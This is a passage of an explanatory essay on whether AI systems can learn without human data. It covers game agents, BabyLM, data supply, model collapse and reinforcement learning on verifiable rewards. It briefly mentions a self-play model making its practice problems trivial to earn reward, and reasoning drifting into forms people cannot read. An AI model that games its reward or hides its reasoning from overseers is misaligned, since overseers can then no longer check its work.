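People who tried 16 tasks inside the simulator could complete 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. But the simulator has limits, even in Minecraft. Its memory covers only the last 9.6 seconds, and the items a player is carrying sometimes change for no reason. A program that practises there might learn to rely on things that aren't true of the real game. A learned simulator also depends on its recordings, so it is least reliable for actions that nobody has tried.

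DeepMind's SIMA 2, also from November 2025, shows how human examples can become less important later in training. It follows instructions in 3D video games and first learned from recordings of people playing. In new games, it can improve by practising alone. However, DeepMind's language model Gemini sets the tasks and judges the results, so the knowledge Gemini learned from human writing still guides the practice.

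### When can a program do without human examples?

Four conditions explain most of these results. As in board games, a program needs a fast, accurate simulator and a reliable reward. It also has to find something useful by chance often enough to learn from it, and the task must not require it to match the habits of people it hasn't trained with.

| Task | Fast, accurate simulator | Clear reward | Manageable exploration | Can ignore human conventions |
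|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dota 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes, with extra rewards | Yes |
| StarCraft II | Yes | Yes | Not in DeepMind's test | Yes |
| Finding diamonds in Minecraft | Yes | Yes | Yes, with rewards along the way | Yes |
| Diplomacy or Hanabi with people | Yes, but without the people | Yes | Yes | No |
| Household robots | Not yet | Often not | Rarely | Only for some tasks |

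Better algorithms have made the most progress on exploration. In 2023, a program partly solved a task that had looked impossible without human examples in 2022, and it used far less computing power. AlphaStar's poor result without human games may therefore be due more to the methods of 2019 than to StarCraft itself. Algorithms can also learn a simulator from recordings, though someone or something has to make the recordings first.

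Conventions are different because, like English vocabulary, they depend on what people happen to do. A program could learn them by playing with people, but people play slowly and get tired of partners who make no sense, so it is much easier to start with records of earlier games.

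## How much human text do language models need?

Language models depend on human records far more than the game-playing programs do. Estimates of how much speech children hear range from about 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by age 12. Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues (2023), in *Call for Papers*, announced BabyLM, a competition to train language models on roughly as much language as a child gets, and set the upper limit at 100 million words. By contrast, the Chinese company Alibaba says it pretrained Qwen3, a model it released in April 2025 for anyone to download, on about 36 trillion tokens. An English token averages about three-quarters of a word, which gives these rough ratios:

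| | Words | Compared with a child |
|---|---|---|
| Speech a child hears by about age 12 | Under 100 million | 1 |
| Qwen3's pretraining data | About 27 trillion | 270,000 |
| Usable public human text | About 225 trillion | 2.25 million |

Qwen3's data covers 119 languages and includes some text generated by earlier Qwen models rather than written by people. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) gives a smaller ratio, of three or four orders of magnitude. That is about right for models from 2022, such as DeepMind's Chinchilla, which was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

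The last row of the table comes from *Will we run out of data?* (2024), in which Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated the stock of human text at about 300 trillion tokens. Their research institute, Epoch AI, gives a 90% confidence interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. The estimate covers only text good enough for training and allows for using it more than once. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as new text, but the benefit of further passes fell quickly.

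Villalobos and colleagues expected language models to use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032. If the largest training sets doubled every year from Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens, they would reach 300 trillion in about three years. But Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues had earlier forecast, in *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022), that high-quality text would run out before 2026, so the date has already moved once. If the text did run out, developers could still train models, but they could no longer improve them by adding ever more new text.

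### Is the comparison with children fair?

A child and a language model end up with different abilities. Few 12-year-olds can write software in several programming languages or summarise a tax treaty, but Qwen3 can attempt both. Some of its extra training text gives it this breadth. It would be fairer to ask how much text a model needs to match a child at things the child can do.

Children also learn by seeing and acting, as LeCun has argued. He calculates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, if the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second, has taken in about 115 trillion bytes. Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens would take up about 140 trillion bytes, so by this measure the child and the model have received similar amounts of data. However, much of what a child sees is repetitive, like the later frames of the falling apple. Blind children also learn to speak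 fluently, though sometimes a little later than sighted ones.

Pictures haven't helped the BabyLM models so far. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) reports that no entry trained on images and text beat the organisers' baselines, and no entry in the track for learning by interaction beat the text-only entries in the main track. This is weak evidence about children, since captioned photographs are a poor substitute for handling objects. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) says that the ready-made image features the competition supplied may also have held the models back.

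Evolution gives children another advantage. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that animals learn quickly because their brains are already wired for what they need to learn. But a genome is too small to hold a complete wiring diagram, so it can only hold rules for growing a brain. Zador calls this limit the "genomic bottleneck". The human brain has about 10^11 neurons, each with at least 1,000 connections. It takes about 37 bits to specify where one connection goes, so a list of all 10^14 would take 3.7 × 10^15 bits. The genome has about 3 billion letters of 2 bits each, which is roughly 600,000 times too few bits for that list.

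So a newborn isn't comparable to an untrained network, but the size of the genome limits what evolution could have supplied. The whole genome amounts to about 750 megabytes, enough to store around 130 million words of plain English, and it also has to specify the rest of the body. Evolution can't have given children anything like the other 27 trillion words, so it must have given them something compact, such as a good learning algorithm and some useful assumptions. This is good evidence that a learner can be far more sample efficient than today's language models, but not that it can do without human data, because children get their words from other people.

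### Saving computing power is different from saving data

Most published figures for progress in AI algorithms don't measure sample efficiency. For example, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months since 2012. The amount of text needed didn't necessarily fall at the same rate.

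Some improvements in training have required more text. DeepMind trained Chinchilla with about as much computing power as its earlier model Gopher, but gave it a quarter as many *parameters* (the adjustable numbers in a network) and nearly five times as much text. Chinchilla learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, compared with Gopher's 300 billion, and did better on most tests.

Developers have since trained models on even more text relative to their size, because a small model is cheaper to run. Chinchilla's designers recommended about 20 tokens per parameter. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers now use as many as 2,000. Some of the text used to train today's models is therefore there to save money, and the size of their training sets doesn't show how little text they need.

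### Training on a child's share of words

BabyLM tests this more directly. Entrants can train on 100 million words or, in a smaller track, 10 million. Since 2025 the rules have also limited rereading, so that a model can read at most ten times its allowance in total. Charpentier and colleagues report these average scores on language tasks in the 2025 competition:

| | 10 million words | 100 million words |
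|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, a standard design from 2019 | 49.1 | 55.4 |
| GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner | 57.3 | 63.0 |
| Best new entry in 2025 | 58.3 | 58.4 |

GPT-BERT learns both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. Trained on 10 million words, it did better than GPT-2 trained on 100 million, so at this scale improving the algorithm helped more than using ten times as much text. But in the larger track, no new entry in 2025 beat the previous year's winner.

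Some of the 2025 models told grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones about as well as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta, but they did worse than both Llama and people on tests of understanding. Charpentier and colleagues also describe a study by Raha Askari and colleagues in which models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at recognising when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation.

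The small models also can't reliably learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt. The organisers considered testing them this way and gave up. They cite earlier research that found the parts of a network responsible for this kind of learning develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training.

On 8 September, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had the highest score in the 10-million-word track of the 2026 competition, averaging 42.25 over nine measures. The best entry from another team scored 41.80. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* describes the leading entry, for which an AI research system called Qiushi Engine ran the experiments. The 2026 scores can't be compared with the 2025 ones because the tests are different.

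The leading entries got between 67% and 73% on grammar, where guessing would get 50%. On everyday physical common sense, they scored between 36 and 41, where guessing would get 37.5. The models also did badly when they had to keep track of objects that someone had moved. Ten million words seem to be enough to learn a fair amount of grammar but hardly anything about how objects behave. Toddlers learn how objects behave by playing with them, so text may be an inefficient way to teach it.

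It's also unclear how much we can learn about children from these models. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) found no consistent pattern in whether speech addressed to children helps the models learn, and concluded that the models learn by different principles than infants do.

### Buying data efficiency with computing power

Kim and colleagues, at Stanford, asked how much a model could learn from 200 million tokens of web text if computing power were unlimited. The obvious approaches are to read the text more often or use a bigger network. Both work for a while, but then the model begins to memorise its training text and gets worse at predicting new text. The researchers made two main changes:

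1. **Stronger weight decay.** This is a constant pull on the network's parameters towards zero, which discourages memorising. The best setting for their larger networks was about 30 times the usual one.
2. **Ensembles.** They trained several networks separately on the same text and averaged their predictions. Each network seems to pick up somewhat different patterns.

They measured *loss*, which is the model's average surprise at each token of new text. With the first change alone, the loss followed

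loss ≈ 3.43 + 0.05 / *N*^1.02

where *N* is the number of parameters in billions. A bigger network gets closer to 3.43 but never below it. With ensembles as well, the estimated limit fell to 3.17, compared with 3.75 for the best standard model. A loss of 3.75 is about as uncertain as a choice among 43 equally likely tokens, and 3.17 is like a choice among 24.

Kim and colleagues calculate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to reach a loss of 3.17, the figure they project for an infinite number of infinitely large networks. The best ensemble they trained had five networks of 1.4 billion parameters each, and the standard method would need 3.75 times as much text to match it. For this much text, Chinchilla's rule would suggest a single network of 10 million parameters, one 700th of the ensemble's total.

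The same paper reports a 17.5-fold reduction in the data needed for training on mathematical text. An ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens did slightly better on three maths tests than one model trained on 73 billion. The reduction is less impressive than it looks, partly because the larger run used another team's original settings, so some of the difference comes from better tuning. All the models also started from a version of Llama that had already been through ordinary pretraining.

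In March 2026, qlabs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* claimed that an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total learned as much from 100 million tokens as a standard model would from 1 billion. A hundred million tokens is about 75 million words, which is within the range of what a child hears. But a standard model trained on 1 billion tokens is still far less capable than a 12-year-old, and so is the ensemble.

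Nobody has shown that these savings last at the scale of the best models. Kim and colleagues predict that the saving will stay roughly constant as the amount of text grows, but they tested only up to 1.6 billion tokens, and Qwen3 learned from over 20,000 times as many. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) give a reason to doubt this prediction in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*. They repeated and paraphrased text for models with 14 million to 600 million parameters, and found that extra computing power became a worse substitute for new text as the models and the supply of text grew. They didn't use ensembles, so the two results don't strictly conflict. Even if a tenfold saving did carry over to Qwen3, the model would still need about 27,000 times as many words as a child.

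### Learning an unfamiliar game

A model can also be sample efficient in learning a new task after pretraining. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, measures this with small video games that come without instructions. Players have to find out what the controls do and how to win. People can solve every game, and a model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with them.

When the ARC Prize Foundation released the ARC-AGI-3 test in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports that the new model scored 62.7% with the Foundation's Standard harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to the games, and the Standard one doesn't favour any developer. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps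 in view.

DreamerV3 needed about 1,400 hours of play to find diamonds in Minecraft, so learning a game in a small number of actions is a big improvement in sample efficiency. But GPT-6 Astra had already learned from human text, which may be why it learns new games so quickly, just as an adult who picks up a card game in an evening draws on decades of experience. The BabyLM models' trouble with learning from a prompt fits this explanation. If it's right, a model could need very little data for each new task, but only after training on a huge amount.

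### Model collapse

Developers who run short of human text could train models on text written by earlier models. Doing this carelessly leads to *model collapse*, in which models lose variety and accuracy as each one learns from the output of the last. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) explains this as a feedback loop. Each model produces a simplified version of the text it learned from, and the next model learns from that version.

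When each model learns only from text generated by the previous one, rare things disappear first. Suppose a word makes up one in every 1,000 words of the original text, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly generates 1,000 words to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that the word won't appear. If it doesn't, the successor wouldn't learn it, and neither would any later model.

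Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated the effect in 2023. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it continue passages from them, and trained the next model on the continuations. They repeated this several times, and the ninth-generation model continued a passage about medieval buildings with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. When the researchers kept 10% of the original text in each round, the models got only slightly worse.

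In 2024 Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared two approaches, replacing the old data in each round and adding to it. They worked out the mathematics for a simple case, fitting a linear formula to noisy data. If each generation's data replace the last, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations, so it is ten times as large after ten. If the data accumulate, each new batch is a smaller share of the total and adds less error. The second generation adds a quarter of the original error, the third a ninth, and so on, so the total never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the original error.

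They found the same pattern in small language models, which got worse when generated text replaced the original data but not when it was added to it. The original text was children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so keeping the original data helped even though people hadn't written it. Kim and colleagues also object that the comparisons didn't match the amount of data or computing power, which matters because a model whose data accumulate has more to learn from.

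Kim and colleagues' experiment shows that training on a model's output can even help. They had a 300-million-parameter model write text, mixed it with the original 200 million tokens, and trained a new model of the same size on the mixture. The new model's loss was about 3.43, compared with 3.57 for the best model of that size trained without the generated text. That text can't have contained any new facts about the world. The first model had left a lot unlearned in the original text, and the second round of training extracted more of it.

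A laboratory can keep its archive of human text, but it can't control how people write in future. Zhong and colleagues simulated a population that learns skills by copying its most skilled members, assuming that AI makes copying more accurate but reduces variation. When AI did most of the work, halving both copying error and variation, people improved quickly at first. After 18 generations, they had fallen behind a population that used AI only for suggestions, with 20% less error and 5% less variation than usual. As in the Cultural Brain Hypothesis, progress depended on a few copies turning out better than the original. The reductions in error and variation were assumed rather than measured, but if AI does have these effects, new human text will also become less useful for training.

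### Paying experts for new data

AI labs also pay people to create data that isn't available on the web. Mercor, a company that recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other specialists for this work, said in October 2025 that it was paying them over $1.5 million a day, at an average of more than $85 an hour. That is up to about 17,600 hours a day. If each hour produced 500 words, a year's work would total about 3 billion words, or roughly one ten-thousandth of Qwen3's pretraining data.

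The laboratories pay these rates for solutions to difficult problems and for experts' judgements of whether a model's answer is any good, clearly not for volume. They also buy environments in which models can practise. The Information, a technology news site, reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on these environments over the following year.

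This spending is better evidence that human knowledge gives models a head start than that models need it. A laboratory has reason to hire an expert whenever that costs less than letting a model find the answer itself, even if the model would eventually find it.

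## Can a language model trained on human text teach itself the rest?

Experts' worked solutions are expensive, and a model that only imitates experts may never do better than they do. After pretraining, many developers now have the model attempt problems, check its answers with a verifier, and use reinforcement learning to make successful attempts more likely. The model still starts from human text, but nobody has to show it how to solve the problems.

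### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek gave the best-known demonstration in January 2025. It created DeepSeek-R1-Zero by training a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, to reason without any worked solutions from people. People still supplied the questions. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists 26,000 maths questions from exams and competitions, along with problems in programming, science and logic. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically.

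Each step of training worked like this:

1. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, with its reasoning before each answer.
2. A program compared each final answer with the known one, or ran the model's code on test cases. It ignored how the model had got there, apart from a small formatting rule.
3. Training made the better answers to each question more likely and the worse ones less likely.

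The size of each adjustment depends on

*A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation

where *r* is the reward for one answer, and the mean and standard deviation are for all 16 answers to that question. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 are correct. Each correct answer then gets an *A* of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one answer is correct, it gets +3.87, so a rare success has a bigger effect. If all 16 are wrong, they all equal the mean, and the model learns nothing from the question.

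DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps, producing about 5.3 million answers. It measured progress on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong secondary-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or to 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of several answers to each question. Some summaries, such as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), give 71.0%, the figure in an earlier version of DeepSeek's paper, instead of 77.9%.

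Training also changed the model in ways that nobody had directly rewarded. Its reasoning grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and the model began to check its own work and try other methods. At one point in training, it suddenly started using the word "wait" much more often.

Some of the reasoning switched between English and Chinese, the two main languages of the pretraining text. Training didn't discourage this, since a correct answer earned the same reward in any mixture of languages. When DeepSeek later added a reward for keeping to one language, the model did slightly worse on its tests. So practice can make reasoning harder for people to read, which is also a safety concern.

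DeepSeek then built DeepSeek-R1, adding training stages that improved the model's usefulness to people much more than its maths. Human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational style, and a language model used their versions as examples for rewriting more. After training on a few thousand of these rewrites, R1 scored 59.0% on the AIME. Another round of reinforcement learning raised this to 74.0%, and further training brought it to 79.8%, slightly above R1-Zero. On a test of following instructions, the final model scored 83.3%, compared with 46.6% for R1-Zero.

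AlphaGo Zero also learned without human examples of good play, but it began by playing at random, whereas DeepSeek-V3-Base could already solve about one AIME problem in six. It had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. DeepSeek acknowledges that this text included a lot of worked reasoning, and that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. It says this exposure enabled the model to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

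DeepMind's AlphaProof has a stricter verifier because it writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. Its problems also came mainly from people. DeepMind collected about a million problems in ordinary mathematical language and used a language model to translate them into tens of millions of formal versions. Even a bad translation could be useful practice if AlphaProof proved or disproved it. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems after people had translated them by hand. It took up to three days to solve some of them, while human contestants get nine hours for all six. On the hardest problems, it made up variations and practised on those first.

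### Absolute Zero

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) went further and had the model invent all its own practice problems. Each problem involves a short computer program, an input and the output the program produces, with one part missing. The model has to predict the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits several examples.

The training repeats four stages:

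1. **Propose.** The model sees a few earlier problems and writes a different one. For most problems, this means a program and an input.
2. **Check.** A computer runs the program. It rejects programs that crash, use certain risky commands or give different outputs when run twice. Otherwise, the output becomes part of the problem, so the correct answer is known without anyone having to supply it.
3. **Solve.** The same model tries to solve the problem, and the computer checks its answer.
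4. **Train.** Reinforcement learning improves the model both at proposing problems and at solving them.

The only example Zhao and colleagues gave the model was a program that returns its input, and they say the model could have started without it.

A model that chose its own problems could easily earn rewards by making them trivial. To prevent this, the proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds. If *s* is the share of attempts that are correct, then

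reward = 1 − *s*, or 0 if *s* is 0 or 1

If the model solves a problem in 2 of 8 attempts, its success rate *s* is 0.25 and the proposer's reward is 0.75. If it solves the problem in none or all of the attempts, the reward is 0, because the problem is either too hard or too easy to learn from.

The formula gives its highest reward, 0.875, when only 1 attempt in 8 succeeds, though Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, tried a reward that was highest when half the attempts succeeded. Final accuracy was 2% lower, so the exact shape of the reward may not matter much.

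Zhao and colleagues tested the method on two versions of Qwen2.5, an Alibaba model with 7 billion parameters. One was the ordinary base model and the other had extra training on code. They compared the results with those of other teams that had used reinforcement learning on human-selected problems:

| Starting model | Practice problems | Code | Maths | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
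| Ordinary | 57,000 selected maths problems | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Ordinary | Its own | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Coder | None | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Coder | 22,000 selected coding problems | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| Coder | Its own | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |

The coder model averaged 50.4, 1.8 points above the best earlier model in the comparison. Its maths score rose by 15.2 points even though it had practised only on code. But the earlier model had started from the ordinary version of Qwen, and when Zhao and colleagues started from that version too, their method scored 1.8 points lower than training on human-selected problems. Inventing problems therefore worked about as well as using human ones, and which was better depended on the starting model.

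"Zero Data" in the paper's subtitle refers only to the practice stage. Qwen had already learned from trillions of tokens of text, so it could write Python and follow written instructions. Zhao and colleagues also chose the types of problem and wrote the prompts for generating them.

The gains depended heavily on the starting model. The average score rose by 13.2 points for the 14-billion-parameter coder version of Qwen, 10.2 for the 7-billion version and 5.7 for the 3-billion version. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which started with a much lower score, gained only 3.2. The weaker models fell further behind, which suggests that practice did not make up for poor pretraining.

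### Does practice add ability?

If the gains depend so much on pretraining, practice might only be drawing out what the model could already do. The first major test of this idea was Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Zhao, who led the work on Absolute Zero, was one of the co-authors. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was correct. If a model has probability *p* of solving a problem on one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is

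1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

For example, suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each of two problems on each attempt. With 256 attempts, it has a 92% chance of solving each one. Training then raises its chance on the first problem to 60% and reduces its chance on the second to zero. The average for a single attempt rises from 1% to 30% because the model solves the first problem much more reliably, but the average for 256 attempts falls from 92% to 50% because it can no longer solve the second.

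Yue and colleagues found this pattern in maths, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them as the number of attempts increased. On one maths test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. On a recent AIME, the base models could also solve almost every problem that their trained versions could.

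A model with hundreds of attempts might get some answers right by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning on the hardest problems. On one set of school maths problems, the base model gave at least one valid solution to 24 of the 25 they checked. Luck is even less likely to explain correct answers in programming, where the code has to pass a series of tests.

They also looked at *distillation*, which trains a model on worked solutions from a stronger one. This improvement lasted no matter how many attempts they allowed. Distillation is a form of social learning, so the result fits Henrich's view that learning a technique from someone who knows it is easier than inventing it.

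Chae and colleagues repeated the test on Absolute Zero. The base models again did better with many attempts, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. Chae and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that practice can't produce solutions to which the base model gives no probability. But a language model normally gives every possible text some probability, however tiny, so the practical limit is whether a good solution is likely enough to turn up during training.

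Practice can matter a great deal even if it only makes existing abilities more reliable. A model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts isn't much use unless something can pick out the right answer. Reliability also makes longer tasks possible. If a task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it will finish about once in a million attempts. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it will finish in about 12% of attempts.

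### Problems the base model never solved

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, looked for a clearer case of new ability. They based a new programming language and new puzzles on Manufactoria, a 2010 video game about building machines that sort robots. No model could have seen the language or the puzzles during pretraining. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model failed all the test puzzles of one type, even with 128 attempts at each.

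Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't help, because if every attempt fails there is no success to learn from. The researchers began by giving partial credit for each test that a program passed. Like the clicks in the lock example, this showed the model when it was getting closer. They then went back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 more steps, the model solved less than 1% of the puzzles. Then its success rate rose suddenly, and it eventually solved all of them.

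This is good evidence that practice can produce useful abilities that were out of reach before. Sun and colleagues also cite an earlier project, ProRL, in which prolonged training helped a model with puzzles its base model did badly on. But their own model could already program, and people had designed the tests that gave partial credit. In separate tasks about bouncing balls, trained models could often handle harder versions or combine skills they had learned separately. They did much worse when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

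In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain how Yue's results could hide new abilities. If a model solves a problem once in 8 attempts, it will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256. More practice on that problem can't improve the 256-attempt score, but it can make the model's answers less varied and so worsen its performance on other problems. When the researchers followed one model through training, it became able to solve some problems it had previously failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number.

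They then adjusted the training to concentrate on problems the model rarely or never solved. This table shows the percentage of problems solved within 256 attempts:

| Maths test | Before training | After ordinary training | After adjusted training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5 | 68.7 | 78.5 |
| MinervaMath | 80.9 | 72.4 | 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

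The adjusted training prevented the losses, but the only large gain was on the AIME, which has 30 problems, so a 10-point gain means solving three more. All the experiments used one set of training problems and models of about 7 billion parameters. The results show that ordinary training causes some of the narrowing Yue found, but they are weaker evidence that practice alone can greatly expand what a model can do.

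When every attempt fails, Chen's method makes those wrong answers less likely, which leaves more probability for answers the model hasn't tried. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used a teacher instead. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems near the limit of the model's ability and trained it on the teacher's worked solutions before resuming reinforcement learning. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 points on average, while ordinary reinforcement learning reduced it by 0.5. A few dozen worked solutions seem to have made a big difference, which supports the head-start claim more than the bypass claim.

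Other 2026 results are harder to interpret. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, report that training raised first-attempt accuracy from 58.0% to 61.3% and the share of problems solved within 256 attempts from 94.5% to 96.9%. They conclude that the model already had the knowledge. That is reasonable for the 94.5% of problems it could already solve before training, but the increase to 96.9% is the opposite of what Yue found and could mean the model learned something new.

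They also used simple classifiers to look inside the model for signs of mistakes in its reasoning. The classifiers worked about equally well throughout training, which suggests practice hadn't made the model better at recognising mistakes. However, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes 13 internal features that had no detectable link to reasoning early in training and a significant one by the end. The two studies measured different things, so both could be right. A feature might also have existed in the base model before it became useful for reasoning.

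The answer may depend on the model's size. In *LUMOS* (2026), models with 7 billion parameters learned to solve school maths problems either by imitating worked solutions or by reinforcement learning. On new problems, the models trained by imitation got about 18% right, and those trained by reinforcement learning got about 74%. The gap was much smaller with 32 billion parameters. The researchers infer that reinforcement learning builds new reasoning ability in small models and mostly improves reliability in larger ones, but the smaller gap could also mean that larger models are better at learning from examples.

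The dispute is hard to settle with ordinary language models because researchers can't easily tell whether a skill was absent from the base model, merely unlikely to appear, or present in its training text. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) makes this point and proposes pretraining a model from scratch on simple symbolic operations, so that researchers know exactly what its training data contains.

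*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) had already used controlled pretraining and concluded that the two sides don't really conflict. Practice added ability when pretraining had left room for improvement and the problems were just beyond what the model could do. Otherwise, it mostly made existing abilities more reliable. It didn't help the model apply its skills in a new context unless pretraining had included at least a little of that context.

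The evidence so far suggests that practice can combine and extend what a model learned from people, sometimes enough to solve problems it had never solved before, but none of these experiments shows practice replacing that knowledge.

### New theorems and an enzyme

Most tests of reasoning use problems that somebody has already solved. A model that finds something nobody knew would be stronger evidence that training on human text doesn't limit it to human knowledge.

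On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with formal proofs in Lean. By 7 October, outside mathematicians had had only one day to examine them, far too little to judge so many. The Next Web, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI warns that the results without formal proofs may contain errors.

A proof that passes Lean's checks is very unlikely to contain a logical mistake, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended one. For example, if its assumptions contradict each other, a proof is easy to find but worthless. People also have to search earlier work to see whether the result is new, and decide whether it is interesting.

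If even a modest share of the results are correct, new and interesting, they will be strong evidence that a model can go beyond its human sources, but weaker evidence that it could have managed without them. The questions and definitions in such work usually come from earlier mathematicians, and Lean proofs often draw on a large, human-built library of formal mathematics. Mathematics is also like Go in that the answers follow from the rules, whereas most sciences depend on observation too.

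Biology is a harder test because a theory about an enzyme has to match what happens in living things. In September 2026, Anthropic said its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to The New York Times, a group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

If the group is right, some of the knowledge behind the discovery came from living researchers rather than from Claude's reasoning or pretraining text. Claude might still have contributed something important, such as connecting their findings to other evidence. To judge how much, we would need to know what the researchers told it, what it proposed in response and who ran the confirming experiments. Until we know that, the case is better evidence that AI can help with discoveries than that it can make them independently.

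### Models trained on old text

One way to avoid this confusion is to train a model only on text from before a discovery and see whether it can make the discovery itself. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, has suggested testing whether a model that knows only what physicists knew before Einstein could come up with relativity. This would be much fairer than expecting a machine to deduce relativity from a falling apple, because the model would have the theories and measurements Einstein had.

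Some models of this kind already exist. In December 2025 a team including the economic historian Hans-Joachim Voth announced Ranke-4B, a family of models with 4 billion parameters. The team trained them from scratch on 80 billion tokens of historical text, with cut-off dates ranging from 1913 to 1946. The models are mainly meant to help historians explore how people of the time wrote and thought.

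If a model like this failed to discover relativity, we would learn very little, because the small amount of digitized old writing may not be enough to train a strong reasoner. Qwen3 had about 450 times as much pretraining text. A success would be much more informative, provided that no later text had entered the training data through a modern introduction or a wrong date. The researchers would also have to avoid giving hints. For example, asking the model to reconsider whether time passes at the same rate for everyone would give away much of what made Einstein's idea difficult.

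These models could also test Silver and Sutton's worry that AI inherits human errors. Researchers could give a model trained on text up to 1913 experimental results that conflict with the beliefs of that time, and see whether practice leads it to abandon those beliefs. If it did, human data would look less like a limit on what AI can learn. But the model would still have learned language, mathematics and what counts as an explanation from people, so even if it produced a new theory of physics, that would only show that AI can surpass human knowledge after starting with it.

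## Could an AI start with no human knowledge at all?

Every language model described so far learned from human writing before it practised anything. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, hopes to skip that first stage. His new company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to build a system that learns everything for itself. *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the essay he wrote with Richard Sutton in 2025, is less radical because it accepts some human data at the start.

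### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton think AI gained something and lost something when researchers turned to language models. Programs like AlphaZero discovered strategies that nobody had taught them, but only in simulations with a single, precisely defined goal. Language models can attempt a huge variety of tasks, but they depend on what people already know. Silver and Sutton want AI that can do both, and they propose four changes:

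- An AI should have one continuous stream of experience that lasts for months or years. Chatbots usually carry little or nothing from one conversation to the next. A language tutor with a longer memory could notice in June that a student had forgotten January's vocabulary, and change how it teaches.
- It should act on the world in more ways than by writing text, for example by running code, pointing a telescope or controlling a robot arm in a laboratory.
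- Its rewards should come from the measured consequences of its actions. A system looking for a stronger material would learn from tests of the material's strength, and the tutor from exam results.
- It should plan by predicting what its actions will cause, and it should be free to reason in whatever internal form works best. Silver and Sutton doubt that human language is the most efficient one.

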